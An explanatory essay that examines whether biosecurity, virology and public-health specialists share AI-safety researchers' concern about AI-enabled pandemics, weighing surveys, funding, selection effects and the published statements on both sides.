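# Do biosecurity and virology specialists share the worry about AI-enabled pandemics?

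## The worry, the specialists and what counts as a minority view

An AI-enabled pandemic would be a disease outbreak that people start, by accident or on purpose, with real help from artificial intelligence. No known outbreak has started this way, but the possibility ranks high among the near-term dangers that AI-safety researchers discuss, and the leading AI companies test their models for it before release. How serious the danger is depends largely on facts about viruses, laboratories and weapons programmes, and most of the people who know those facts best work outside AI. Finding out how many of them share the worry is hard, partly because "the experts" and "concerned" have no fixed meanings.

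### Two kinds of AI, two kinds of harm

Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher then finishing a doctorate at Oxford, set out the standard framing of the worry in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). He separated two classes of system. A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Claude, is trained on text and answers questions or carries out tasks in words. A biological design tool is trained on biological data and predicts or designs proteins, genes or genomes. Sandbrink argued that LLMs might let more people attempt biological harm, because a patient, expert-like assistant reduces how much a person has to know at the start. Design tools might let people who are already skilled do worse harm. He was most troubled by the combination, which would increase both the worst possible harm and the number of people able to cause it. He also called these risks largely speculative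 and asked for experiments.

Most later writers kept his division, sometimes under other names. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation, gathered more than 50 people from universities, industry and government to discuss the subject. Its account of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), uses the terms "diffusion" and "amplification". The *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, describes lower barriers and a higher ceiling. Its signatories thought AI-designed pathogens worse than natural ones could become feasible within a few years if nobody builds guardrails, though they said the timing was uncertain.

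An engineered pathogen is a disease-causing organism whose genes someone has deliberately changed or designed. Biologists were engineering pathogens long before AI, so the term covers much more than AI-enabled work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that researchers have used AI to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of these worked in the laboratory. It found no published case of anyone designing a new human pathogen with AI and confirming it by experiment. Specialists can react differently to this record. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026), an opinion piece by a former White House science official, argues for building defences before the capability is proven. Others emphasise how far the technology still has to go. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence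 and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that an AI-generated design may not work, and nobody can tell until someone makes and tests it.

*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the internet alone. To measure it, researchers set two groups the same task, give one the internet and the other the internet plus the AI, and compare the results. A model's score on a biology exam does not measure uplift, because no human user took part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that uplift is also hard to measure because a realistic test of weapons-making could break national law or the treaty against biological weapons, so researchers usually substitute harmless tasks and argue about how well those represent the real one. Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift exists but has so far appeared mainly in work done on a computer. They also warn against quoting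 one figure for everybody, because a beginner, a trained biologist and a state programme start with different capabilities, and a small gain for a state programme could matter more than a large gain for a beginner.

*Tacit knowledge* is practical skill that people learn by doing and under supervision, and that written instructions do not fully convey. Sandbrink noted that it takes several forms, including physical skills such as handling a pipette, small unwritten adjustments to a procedure that a colleague could explain if asked, and knowledge spread across a team whose members know different things. He expected an AI assistant to help least with the physical skills. One of the main disagreements among specialists is how much protection tacit knowledge still gives.

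### Who "the experts" are

Biosecurity means preventing the deliberate misuse of biology and limiting its effects, while biosafety means preventing accidents. But according to the Federation of American Scientists, biosecurity once meant keeping dangerous materials, equipment and knowledge in authorised hands, and some communities and countries now merge it with health security and public health. A pollster who asks for "biosecurity experts" could therefore get a weapons analyst or an epidemiologist, who may have little professional knowledge in common.

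Virologists know how viruses replicate, spread and change, and how often experiments fail, but they knew little about AI when they were last studied closely. In mid-2024, Walsh and Gronvall (2025) interviewed 20 specialists for *Virologist Opinions*, nearly all of them virologists at American universities. Most did not yet use AI routinely in their research, and most had not heard of the methods that AI companies use to test models for dangerous abilities. Very few could say much about the policy debate. Several said, without being asked, that they should be using AI more. Virologists' familiarity with AI has surely grown in the two and a half years since, but it is unclear by how much.

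Someone can also know a pathogen well without having thought much about its misuse. For *Unmet Expectations* (2025), Greene, Relman and Palmer surveyed 127 life scientists at one American research university in early 2022. About 70% of those who answered the question had been trained on laboratory accidents, and 13% on deliberate misuse. When respondents below faculty rank were asked how often they considered deliberate misuse involving their own lab, the most common answer was never or almost never. Most of these people worked with low-risk organisms and had little professional reason to think about misuse, so the result is better evidence about biologists in general than about laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. But a poll of "biologists" would include many people like them, whose answers would be first impressions.

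Biosafety officers inspect laboratories, approve procedures and investigate accidents. They see how people behave at the bench, which hardly anybody else in this debate does. They seem to encounter AI mainly as office software. *AI‑Enabled Lab Safety* (2026), a two-hour webinar from ABSA, the profession's association, taught members to use chatbots for hazard analysis and risk assessment. One webinar is weak evidence about a profession. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft a risk assessment learns something about its mistakes, but little about how it could help a determined attacker.

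Public-health specialists know what outbreaks do to populations and which countermeasures work. They deal mostly with natural disease and tend to judge new threats against it. Some of their institutions have addressed AI. A working group of the Global Health Security Agenda (GHSA), a partnership of governments and organisations, issued the *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity*, whose full title mentions the age of AI. The statement is not evidence of how many epidemiologists have an opinion on the issue.

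Analysts of biological arms control and biodefence study past weapons programmes, the treaty that bans them, and the motives of states and terrorists. They know why earlier attempts failed but may not know what current AI models can do, and researchers who consult them do not always try to fill that gap. For *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026) assembled 13 specialists from German-speaking countries, including some from military and public-health institutes. They chose not to recruit specialists in AI or the other converging technologies because their subject was biosecurity. That choice is defensible, but it means the panel members were informed outsiders on AI.

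Synthetic biologists design and build biological parts, so they are probably the scientists most familiar with biological design tools. They also know how many promising designs fail in the lab. But using a protein-design program teaches them little about whether a chatbot can coach a beginner.

The last group is the biosecurity researchers who concentrate on global catastrophes. They follow AI more closely than any other group here, and some of them design the tests that AI companies run. Their backgrounds range from laboratory biology to policy and forecasting, so some have more bench experience than others. Many have links to effective altruism, a movement that took shape around 2010 and whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Much of the movement came to prioritise disasters that could end or cripple civilisation, especially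 pandemics and advanced AI. "AI-safety circles" is a looser term for the researchers, funders and writers who focus on severe risks from AI. Many of them are connected with effective altruism, but many are not. These groups also share some funders. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in effective altruism and since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid for Sandbrink's doctoral research. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, paid for the Federation of American Scientists' meeting.

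People can belong to more than one of these groups. NTI's signatories include the geneticist George Church, the virologist Oyewale Tomori, a representative of a DNA-synthesis company, the head of the Center for AI Safety and an employee of Anthropic. Another signatory, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, is one of the three researchers who surveyed the life scientists. Because the pool of specialists is small, classifying someone like him as a "microbiologist" or a "biosecurity expert" can change a survey's result. The Federation of American Scientists lists the shortage of people who can keep up with both AI and biology among the field's basic problems.

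### Five things "concerned" can mean

Suppose the groups were sorted out. A specialist who says "I'm concerned about AI and pandemics" could still be answering any of five questions.

*Is the risk real?* This is the easiest question to answer yes to, because a yes means only that an AI-enabled pandemic could happen. In their summary of the literature, Sabra and colleagues describe a strong consensus that the risks exist but only moderate agreement on how close catastrophic misuse is.

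In the 2025 survey *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%. That number looks small, and both readers and the experts who gave it could find it either reassuring or appalling.

Influenza and coronaviruses can cause pandemics without anyone intending harm. A specialist can think engineered pathogens are a serious danger and still rank them well below natural outbreaks, because there are many biological threats and the worst of them are severe.

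A conditional forecast, which gives a probability on the assumption that something else has happened, can estimate whether the risk would grow if AI improved. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of the research organisation GovAI makes such a forecast separately from his estimate of today's risk. He modelled one narrow scenario, in which a lone attacker or a very small group starts an epidemic. He put the chance at 0.15% a year now, and at about 1% a year if AI systems became good enough to coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. Someone who accepts both figures thinks the present risk is low and could rise about sevenfold. The figures are uncertain, and his range for the present risk alone runs from 0.02% to 1.4%.

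Whether the risk of AI-enabled pandemics should get money now depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. Righetti's 0.15% works out at roughly 2,000 expected deaths a year because the rare bad case would kill so many people. The decision depends equally on whether existing defences will be enough. Quite a few scientists think they will be, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (roughly, "the day AI gives rise to bioweapons"), a September 2026 article in Japanese. Support for spending is a poor guide to belief about AI, because better disease surveillance also helps against natural outbreaks. Someone who thinks the AI scenario is far-fetched can therefore support the same budget as someone who worries about it a great deal.

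Take an imagined influenza virologist and an imagined poll of her colleagues. Every figure in the table is invented.

| Question | Her answer | Colleagues who agree with her |
|---|---|---|
| Is the risk real? | Yes | 85% |
| How probable is it? | Under 1% a year | 70% |
| How does it rank against natural outbreaks? | Below them | 80% |
| Would it grow if AI improved? | Yes, severalfold | 40% |
| Should it get money now? | Yes | 35% |

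Her answers are consistent, because she thinks the danger is small today but expects it to grow and wants to prepare before it does. A large majority of her field agrees with her that the risk is real, and about a third agrees with her on funding. Two journalists could report this poll accurately and give readers opposite ideas of what virologists think. One could write that 85% believe the danger is real, and the other that 80% rank it below natural outbreaks and most would not fund work on it.

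### How a minority can look like a majority

Choosing one of the five questions still leaves a problem, because nobody observes a whole field. People see only the specialists who write articles, sign letters, speak at conferences or answer surveys, and specialists' level of concern may affect whether they do these things. If it does, the specialists people see will differ from the field as a whole, which is called a selection effect. Simple algebra shows how large this effect can be.

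Let q be the share of a field that is concerned. Let k be how many times as likely an observer is to come across a concerned member as an unconcerned one. In a given venue, then, concerned people turn up in proportion to kq and unconcerned people in proportion to 1 − q. The share of concerned people among those the observer sees is

p = kq / (kq + 1 − q)

When k = 1, the formula gives p = q, so the visible specialists mirror the field. Suppose instead that 100 people in a field of 1,000 are concerned, so q = 10%. If 40% of the concerned speak up and 2% of the rest do, then k = 20. The observer meets 40 concerned specialists and 18 others, so p = 40/58, or 69%. Even though everyone has reported their views accurately, a view held by 10% of the field appears to be held by more than two-thirds of it.

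The observed 69% could reflect a true share of about 31% if k were 5, or 69% if k were 1. Determining the true share requires independent evidence about k, such as a record of who was invited and who declined.

The value of k, the visibility of concerned specialists relative to the others, changes with the venue and the question. For a public letter of warning it is in effect infinite, since only people who agree will sign. All the signatories are then concerned whatever the field thinks, and the list is evidence only that at least those people hold the view. A long survey about AI and biological weapons may attract people who already find the topic important, which pushes k above 1. It can also fall below 1, because officials who work with classified threat information may have reasons for alarm that they cannot make public, and a journalist who wants balance may seek out a sceptic. If half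 a field is concerned and its concerned members are half as visible as the others, an observer will count a third of the field as concerned.

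## The case that this is a minority worry amplified by AI-safety circles

Podcasts, open letters and newspapers feature many people who worry about AI-enabled pandemics. Sceptics suspect that these people are a small share of those who know about pathogens (a low q in the selection formula), and that money and attention from AI-safety circles have made them easy to find (a high k). Nobody has measured either number, so the sceptics argue indirectly, from the poor quality of the surveys and from what they can see of who speaks and who pays.

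### An argument from missing data

Some of the doubt comes from inside effective altruism, where a 2026 argument started from the premise that virology takes years to learn, so outsiders should rely on what specialists believe rather than on whichever argument sounds convincing. Specialists' beliefs are difficult to determine, however, and a search for surveys about engineered pandemics found three, all with problems. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited for its 2023 survey on existential risks through organisations that already cared about such risks. Only about 3% of the experts it invited to its 2025 survey on LLMs completed it. The third survey, by Sabra and colleagues, had a panel of 13.

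Skeptics argue that the worry may be a fringe one. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor in effective altruism, has made more than $290 million in biosecurity grants, with special attention to engineered pandemics. If specialists mostly regard that danger as remote, it could be seriously misallocating its money.

This argument rests on missing data. It supports the recommendation to run a large poll that does not select people for their views, but it does not show that the worry is fringe. When 97% of the invited experts do not answer, the other 3% cannot show whether the field is mostly alarmed or mostly indifferent. The argument even includes the concession, based on the 13-member panel, that some biosecurity experts probably are concerned.

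The poll also covers engineered pandemics in general, not just those involving AI. A virologist might consider an engineered virus a serious danger but doubt that chatbots make one more likely. Even an excellent poll on engineered pandemics would therefore not show whether specialists worry about AI's role in them.

The lack of data equally weakens the claim that the worry is mainstream. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay addressed to effective altruists, contains the sentence "This is not a fringe concern" and supports it with quotations from two technology executives. Technology executives may know a great deal about what AI models can do, but their statements are weak evidence of what virologists think.

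### Who knows and who speaks

If q is low, the sceptics still have to explain why the concerned minority is so much more visible than everyone else. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI offers an explanation in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* (2026). She interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for a four-part series in the newsletter Second Thoughts. She writes that the people who understand the risks best mostly don't write about them, because they work in laboratories, government agencies or national security. Advocacy and policy organisations fill the gap, she says, and their incentives push them towards worst cases. She considers this a big reason why public discussion makes AI-enabled bioweapons sound nearer and easier than practitioners think they are.

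AI-safety circles could amplify the worry without anyone lying. Laboratory scientists gain little professionally from writing about why an attack would probably fail, and officials who work with secret information may need permission to do so. Organisations that exist to prevent catastrophes, however, have to keep explaining to donors why one could happen. An employee who came to think the danger negligible would probably look for another job, and the organisation's publications would change little.

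Olvera also thinks that people who study AI risk start by asking how AI could help someone build a weapon, while practitioners start by asking what has stopped people so far. The practitioners' answers include a lack of laboratory skill and motive. The editorial introduction to her second essay, *Tacit Knowledge*, suggests that parts of the AI-safety community may be overestimating the threat, at least in the near to medium term.

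Some press coverage fits her account. Jessica Hamzelou's September 2026 article for MIT Technology Review, whose English title is *The specter of AI-enabled bioweapons is a wake-up call for biotech*, opens with warnings from four people who have all worked for AI companies. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who head Anthropic and OpenAI, both wanted to moderate the pace of AI development. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who still works there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. The introduction to the Japanese edition has one short sentence on the scientists who think existing safeguards are enough, and describes them as "quite a few" people.

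The Japanese headline also highlights 40,000 toxic molecules, which researchers generated in six hours by running a drug-discovery system in reverse. Toxic molecules cannot multiply or spread from person to person, so the result is not evidence about pandemics, though a reader could easily take it that way.

Still, the article is weak evidence for the sceptics' case. "Quite a few" could mean a tenth of the field or most of it, and a scientist might consider the safeguards sufficient while still taking the danger seriously. The article's summary also leans towards concern, describing the countermeasures as an imperfect game of cat and mouse and stronger preparation as urgent.

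AI researchers have also complained about who dominates the debate. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and Casper, 2025) discusses media reports in which the heads of think tanks and AI companies shape public debate and policy. The paper, first released in December 2024, reviewed the research and found no immediate risk from the LLMs and biological design tools of the time. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, OpenAI had reversed its earlier assessment by April 2025 and thought its models were approaching a "high" level of biological risk. Sceptics can still cite the review on who dominates the debate, but its findings on what the models can do are out of date.

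AI companies may also have a commercial reason to sound the alarm, because calling their product dangerous implies that it is powerful. In *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), which Portside reprinted from her newsletter, the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina wondered whether the wider warnings that AI could destroy humanity were a ploy to raise a company's valuation before it went public, or a distraction from less popular subjects such as AI's use of natural resources. She didn't know, and guessed that the truth was somewhere in the middle. Hype is a poor explanation for Coxon's warnings, at least, because he left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of acting irresponsibly.

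### Who pays

The $290 million figure is roughly right. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page gives a total of more than $260 million across over 140 grants. In a 2026 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving expected to award more than $100 million in biosecurity grants that year. At that rate, it would award another $30 million in under four months, so the two totals may come from different dates.

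The $290 million is meant for more than the AI worry, though. The fund's stated purpose is to guard against catastrophic biological risks, "especially ones from advanced technology". The 2026 call gives AI as a reason to spend more and faster, because AI could lower barriers for people seeking new biological weapons and because AI systems might one day use biotechnology harmfully themselves. It also names mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses, which well-meaning scientists might create. Older grants listed in Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* include $427,900 to the University of Utah for drugs against henipaviruses, a group of viruses that occur in nature. Open Philanthropy also gave $570,000 to a project on early warning of new pathogens. Grants like these two would still be largely justified if virologists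 dismissed the AI scenario.

Funders connected with effective altruism supply a small share of the money for biosecurity as a whole. A rough estimate for Open Philanthropy, using figures from around 2023, put foundations' spending at about $1 billion a year on a broad definition that includes vaccine development and disease surveillance. The Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation accounted for more than half of this, and funders linked to effective altruism for about 4%, or some $40 million. Governments spent far more than all the foundations combined, possibly as much as $100 billion. These numbers could easily be off by a factor of two or three. If other foundations' giving has not changed since then, Coefficient Giving's planned $100 million would raise the effective altruist share of foundation spending to nearly a tenth.

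A donor could supply only a few percent of biosecurity philanthropy and still pay a large proportion of the people who think about engineered pandemics for a living, because very little philanthropic money for research on global catastrophic biological risks seems to come from outside effective altruism. Those people have time to write reports and a professional reason to talk to journalists. The virologists whom Wellcome or a government pays to study influenza greatly outnumber them, but have no comparable reason to say anything about AI. The sceptics' argument therefore doesn't require one donor to have changed a whole field's opinion, which sounds implausible given the funding figures.

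Grant records show some of how this works. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity Funding for Individuals* records about $540,000 awarded in December 2021 to help people study and work in the field. Other Open Philanthropy grants paid for a biosecurity fellowship at the Council on Strategic Risks ($141,222) and a retreat on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons ($43,484). These sums are tiny beside $260 million, but a retreat doesn't cost much, and the people who attend get to know each other and may be invited to the next one.

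The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, received $5.1 million in general support from the same donor. Its AI–biosecurity policy manager, Richard Moulange, has a doctorate in biostatistical machine learning. In a long podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, he rejected the saying that nature is the worst bioterrorist. He argued that people can do worse, and was deeply concerned that AI could help even a state like Russia do so. His training is relevant and his argument deserves an answer on its merits. But the interview is limited evidence of what specialists in general think, because his job is to think about this risk, a donor worried about it supports his employer, and the podcast comes from the same movement.

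Even some people who share the worry see a problem with podcasts' choice of guests. One of them has observed that few people know both AI and virology, so podcasts tend to settle for an AI specialist who has read some virology, which introduces systematic errors into the discussion.

Partner organisations can also influence what a meeting discusses. The Future of Life Institute was a partner in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable, and participants focused on deliberate misuse when looking for gaps in the understanding of threats. An agency worried mainly about laboratory accidents might have arranged a different conversation with many of the same people.

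There is much less evidence that the grants changed opinion. Donors paid for jobs, fellowships and meetings on the subjects they care about, but that doesn't show that a grant changed anyone's mind or that an organiser turned a sceptic away. People who were already worried may have sought out these donors. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could compare what scientists said before and after they got the money, or compare successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out. Nobody seems to have done either. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* also asked outside researchers to help it quantify biological risk, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to raise alarm.

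### How small advantages multiply

The selection formula shows why the sceptics' story needs no single large bias. It is easier to see in odds. The odds that a visible specialist is concerned equal the odds in the whole field multiplied by k:

p / (1 − p) = k × q / (1 − q)

In a hypothetical field, 10% of specialists are concerned, so the odds that a specialist is concerned are 1 to 9. Concerned specialists are three times as likely as the others to take a job that leaves time to write about catastrophes. Among people with such jobs, the concerned are three times as likely to write for the public, and among those who write, they are twice as likely to appear on a podcast or conference panel. Each ratio applies to the people who got through the previous stage, so the combined ratio, k, is 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. This raises the odds to 18 to 9, so two-thirds of the podcast guests and panellists are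 concerned.

These ratios are invented but not outlandish. An organiser who looked only at the final stage would find just a twofold difference and could honestly say the invitations were reasonably fair. Most of the distortion happened earlier, when people chose their jobs.

The same arithmetic applies to Olvera's interviews. She asked laboratory veterans why attacks are so rare. Concerned specialists might have been a quarter as likely as others to be interviewed, perhaps because many had left the laboratory for policy work. If so, and if the field were evenly divided, she would have interviewed one concerned specialist for every four others, and only 20% of her interviewees would be concerned.

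### Weak points in the case

Olvera does not say how many people she interviewed or how she chose them. She mostly paraphrases what they told her, so readers cannot tell whether a given opinion came from one person or all of them. The people she thanks for comments include Gigi Gronvall, co-author of the interview study of virologists, and Matt Sharkey of RAND, a large policy research organisation. People like these do publish, so the division between silent practitioners and vocal advocates is less clear than she presents it.

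The practitioners Olvera interviewed also disagree with each other. She asked two experts how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. One estimated thousands in universities alone, and possibly tens of thousands with the private sector included. The other's final estimate was 40 to 70 people. Estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred or more do not amount to a consensus among practitioners. According to Olvera, even the most sceptical people she interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI, to eventually make expertise easier to transfer, so they seem to place the risk further in the future rather than reject it.

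Doubters have little trouble getting into print. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* calls the step from digital information to physical work "a significant pinch point". In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out that having the skills for an attack does not mean wanting to carry one out. Two examples are too few to show that sceptics get their fair share of attention, but they make it unlikely that sceptics are almost entirely left out, as they are from a letter that only worried people sign.

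The silence of people in government is harder to interpret than Olvera allows, since secrecy rules may keep worried officials quiet too. Some of the fear about biological weapons comes from what states have done, not from AI-safety funding. In *The Lucretius Problem of Biosecurity*, oliviahelens points to weapons programmes in Russia and North Korea and argues that states have strategic reasons to use biology, because an attack is hard to trace. The officials who follow such programmes most closely seldom write in public, and there is no good reason to count them all as sceptics.

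Even if the sceptics are right about everything so far, and a worried tenth of the field supplies two-thirds of the voices, the worry could still be correct. People who think a danger is serious tend to work on it, and donors who agree tend to fund them, whether the danger is real or the donors are honestly mistaken. The funding therefore explains why the public hears so much about AI and pandemics, but it is almost no evidence about whether the danger exists. It does justify giving less weight to the number of voices, since ten reports from organisations that share a donor and a circle of acquaintances should count for less than ten independent ones.

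If few specialists shared the worry, that would not prove that Coefficient Giving is misallocating its money, either. A danger that 10% of specialists take seriously might deserve a large budget if it could kill millions and nobody else was paying to reduce it. Donors in effective altruism deliberately look for neglected problems, so they will often back concerns that most of a field does not share. They will sometimes find a real danger early and sometimes make a mistake that everyone else has avoided. A good poll would help them tell the difference, particularly if the doubters gave their reasons.

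### Whether virologists are the right people to ask

A more direct reply in defense of the worry is that virologists will underestimate the risk because they do not account for how fast AI is improving, and that AI researchers know more about virology than virologists know about AI. The first claim is plausible, since the virologists Walsh and Gronvall interviewed had heard little about tests of AI models, but the second is asserted without evidence. AI researchers who have read about virology may also overrate what they have learned, because papers and protocols leave out much of what goes wrong in the lab. Even the person who made this reply thought that laboratory work teaches a humility that computer work does not, and still wanted someone to poll virologists.

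A better poll would ask specific questions, such as whether beginners can carry out key laboratory techniques, or how much protection companies provide by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Virologists could answer these without a view on AI, and people who follow AI could estimate how the answers will change. Polling the same virologists every year or so would show whether their opinions changed as AI models improved.

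Somebody would then have to combine the answers, which is easy to do badly. If a virologist gives a beginner a 50% chance at each of five stages, multiplying the answers gives about 3%. But a beginner who gets through one stage has probably shown some talent or found some help, and so has a better than even chance at the next. The true figure would therefore be higher than 3%, perhaps much higher. The poll would have to ask for the chance of success at each stage, assuming success at all the earlier ones. Specialists would also need to agree that the list of stages was complete, and they might not.

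Sceptics also object that an attacker wouldn't bother with a virus when a bomb is so much easier. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing catastrophic pandemics and has built a virology test for AI models, has heard this objection many times. One of its researchers replies that it misses the point, because this kind of biosecurity work deliberately focuses on the largest catastrophes. The researcher argues that someone who wanted to kill tens of millions of people would have only nuclear weapons and pandemics to choose from, and that nuclear weapons are practically impossible to get. An easier way to kill a few people would not achieve that attacker's aim.

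This is a fair answer to the charge that worried researchers have overlooked how rare biological attacks are. They can agree with Olvera about almost every terrorist and still worry about the exception. But it does little to show how many specialists agree with them. The same researcher reports a consensus among colleagues at SecureBio that AI will speed up the making of bioweapons well before it provides adequate defences, but people who doubted that would be less likely to apply for a job there. Open Philanthropy also supports SecureBio's research, including with a grant of $1.4 million over three years. We would expect SecureBio's staff to agree whether or not virologists elsewhere shared the worry.

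## The case that specialists widely share the worry

Beyond groups like SecureBio, former White House officials, a bipartisan commission, geneticists and public-health leaders from several continents have publicly warned about AI and biological weapons. Many of them worked on biology or security long before chatbots existed, and very few work for AI companies. The argument is that people with such different employers and careers would not keep endorsing a fringe worry.

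### The people behind the documents

NTI's statement has the widest range of supporters. Judging by their affiliations, about eight of the 43 signatories work mainly on AI, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Most of the others work in biotechnology, public health or biosecurity policy, including Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and an official of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. Some signatories belong to institutions in China, India, Nigeria, Singapore and South Korea, so the worry extends well beyond British and American think tanks. But Tomori seems to be the only signatory known chiefly as a virologist.

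The signatories feared that AI could make attacks easier and pathogens worse. They argued that it might also help an attacker get past disease surveillance, medicines and the screening of DNA orders, and that weaker defences could make biological weapons look more useful. In their most damaging scenario, a sophisticated attacker uses design tools to create and release a pathogen far more dangerous than any natural one, with consequences as bad as COVID-19 or much worse. They gave no probability for this and acknowledged that building a virus from an AI design is not trivial.

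Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, approach the subject from national security. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who led the project at Harvard's Belfer Center, was President Biden's homeland security adviser. Nine of the 15 contributing authors were graduate students, but the others include Ashish Jha, the physician who coordinated the White House response to COVID-19. The geneticist Eric Lander and the synthetic biologist Drew Endy were advisers. The group thinks AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and automated laboratories are together opening up capabilities that only state programmes used to have, and it wants the US government to require biosecurity tests of high-risk AI systems before release. But four of the six main chapters concern detecting outbreaks, tracing their origin, responding and recovering, and a reader who cared only about natural disease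 could support much of what they propose.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which consists largely of former politicians and senior officials, makes the strongest claim about chatbots. Its *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says that LLMs can already give meaningful technical guidance across the process of engineering a pathogen, whereas NTI's signatories mostly wrote about what might soon become possible. In July 2026, after a public meeting on AI, the commission made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its biodefence programme.

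Views were more mixed at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable, which included congressional staff and government officials as well as researchers. Participants broadly agreed that AI was changing biological risk, but some cautioned that tacit knowledge, variable experiments and poor data still hold biology back, so nobody could say with confidence how quickly AI would translate into uplift. One pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and had tested models built in 2022. According to the organisers, policymakers could err by assuming either that impressive answers mean real-world capability or that today's obstacles will last. Participants agreed more readily on the need for several layers of defence than on the size of the danger.

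Bengio also led the International AI Safety Report 2026, to which about 100 experts contributed. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a set of University of Virginia notes on the report's biological section, highlights that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. The notes also report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all released models with extra biological safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners make weapons.

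Both facts are good reasons for concern, but it is easy to read too much into them. The o3 result is an exam score and doesn't measure uplift. "Could not rule out" is a sensible standard for deciding on a precaution, and a company can meet it while thinking the help improbable. The report covers every kind of risk from general-purpose AI, so its 100 contributors are not all pathogen specialists.

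### Chatbots or design tools

Many of the specialists who signed or wrote these documents focused on AI tools for biological design, whereas AI-safety circles have often described the danger as a chatbot coaching a beginner through an attack. NTI's signatories mention easier access to knowledge, but their examples of recent progress are models that design toxins and other proteins, and their worst scenario involves skilled people using design tools. At the Federation of American Scientists' meeting, several participants emphasised LLMs, while others concentrated on design tools.

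A separate Belfer Center paper describes the near-term worry as LLMs and open-source tools lowering barriers for inexperienced people, and the gravest long-term worry as AI-assisted pathogen design. Someone who shares both worries counts as worried whichever one a poll asks about. But a geneticist who shares only the second can sincerely sign a letter about "AI and the life sciences" while finding the idea of chatbots helping novices far-fetched.

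*A call for built-in biosecurity safeguards for generative AI tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that some of the people building the technology want limits on it. Its 13 authors include AI researchers, the geneticist George Church and staff of two US government agencies. It appeared in *Nature Biotechnology*, which many developers of design tools read.

Other scientists close to design tools have been calmer. In March 2024 a group of protein designers published voluntary commitments on the responsible use of AI in their field, which more than 170 scientists eventually signed. The signatories promised, among other things, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and stated that the benefits of current AI protein design far outweighed the potential for harm. Like NTI's list, this one has the weakness of including only people who were willing to sign. Protein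 designers also had an interest in sounding reassuring, because strict regulation would slow their work.

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a 2025 report from the US National Academies, concluded that the biological AI tools of the time could design toxins and other fairly simple molecules but not a new virus, and that a shortage of suitable data was a main obstacle. On this view, the tools were a real security problem but did not yet pose a pandemic risk. The report's committee studied biological tools, so its finding does not settle how much a chatbot could help a beginner.

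Part of the finding was out of date six months later, when researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released a preprint on the AI-written viruses that infect bacteria.

### "Scientists are worried"

That study's publication in *Science* on 6 August 2026 set off the year's largest burst of press coverage on AI and viruses. Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times that the team's model, Evo, generated about 700,000 candidate genomes. The researchers made the 285 that looked most promising, and 16 of them, about 6%, worked. The team had deliberately excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data, along with similar ones that infect animals, plants and fungi.

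The headline of Kovac's Scientific American article on the study, *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, went on to say that scientists were worried. The worried scientists he quoted were Inglesby and his Johns Hopkins colleague Moritz Hanke, who had written a commentary on the study in *Science*. They welcomed the precaution with the training data but thought other people could partly undo it, and said nobody knew how easy that would be. The news site Common Dreams quoted the same commentary, including its central complaint that the ability to compose viral genomes now exists without the governance to steer it safely. The science writer Philip Ball also used the commentary, in *AI is designing viruses*, to argue that there was no room for complacency. Zimmer interviewed Hanke.

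The four articles that week presented the worries of two specialists from one research centre, though a reader who saw all four headlines could think the whole profession was raising the alarm. The specialists' argument may well be right, and *Science* is selective about whose commentaries it publishes.

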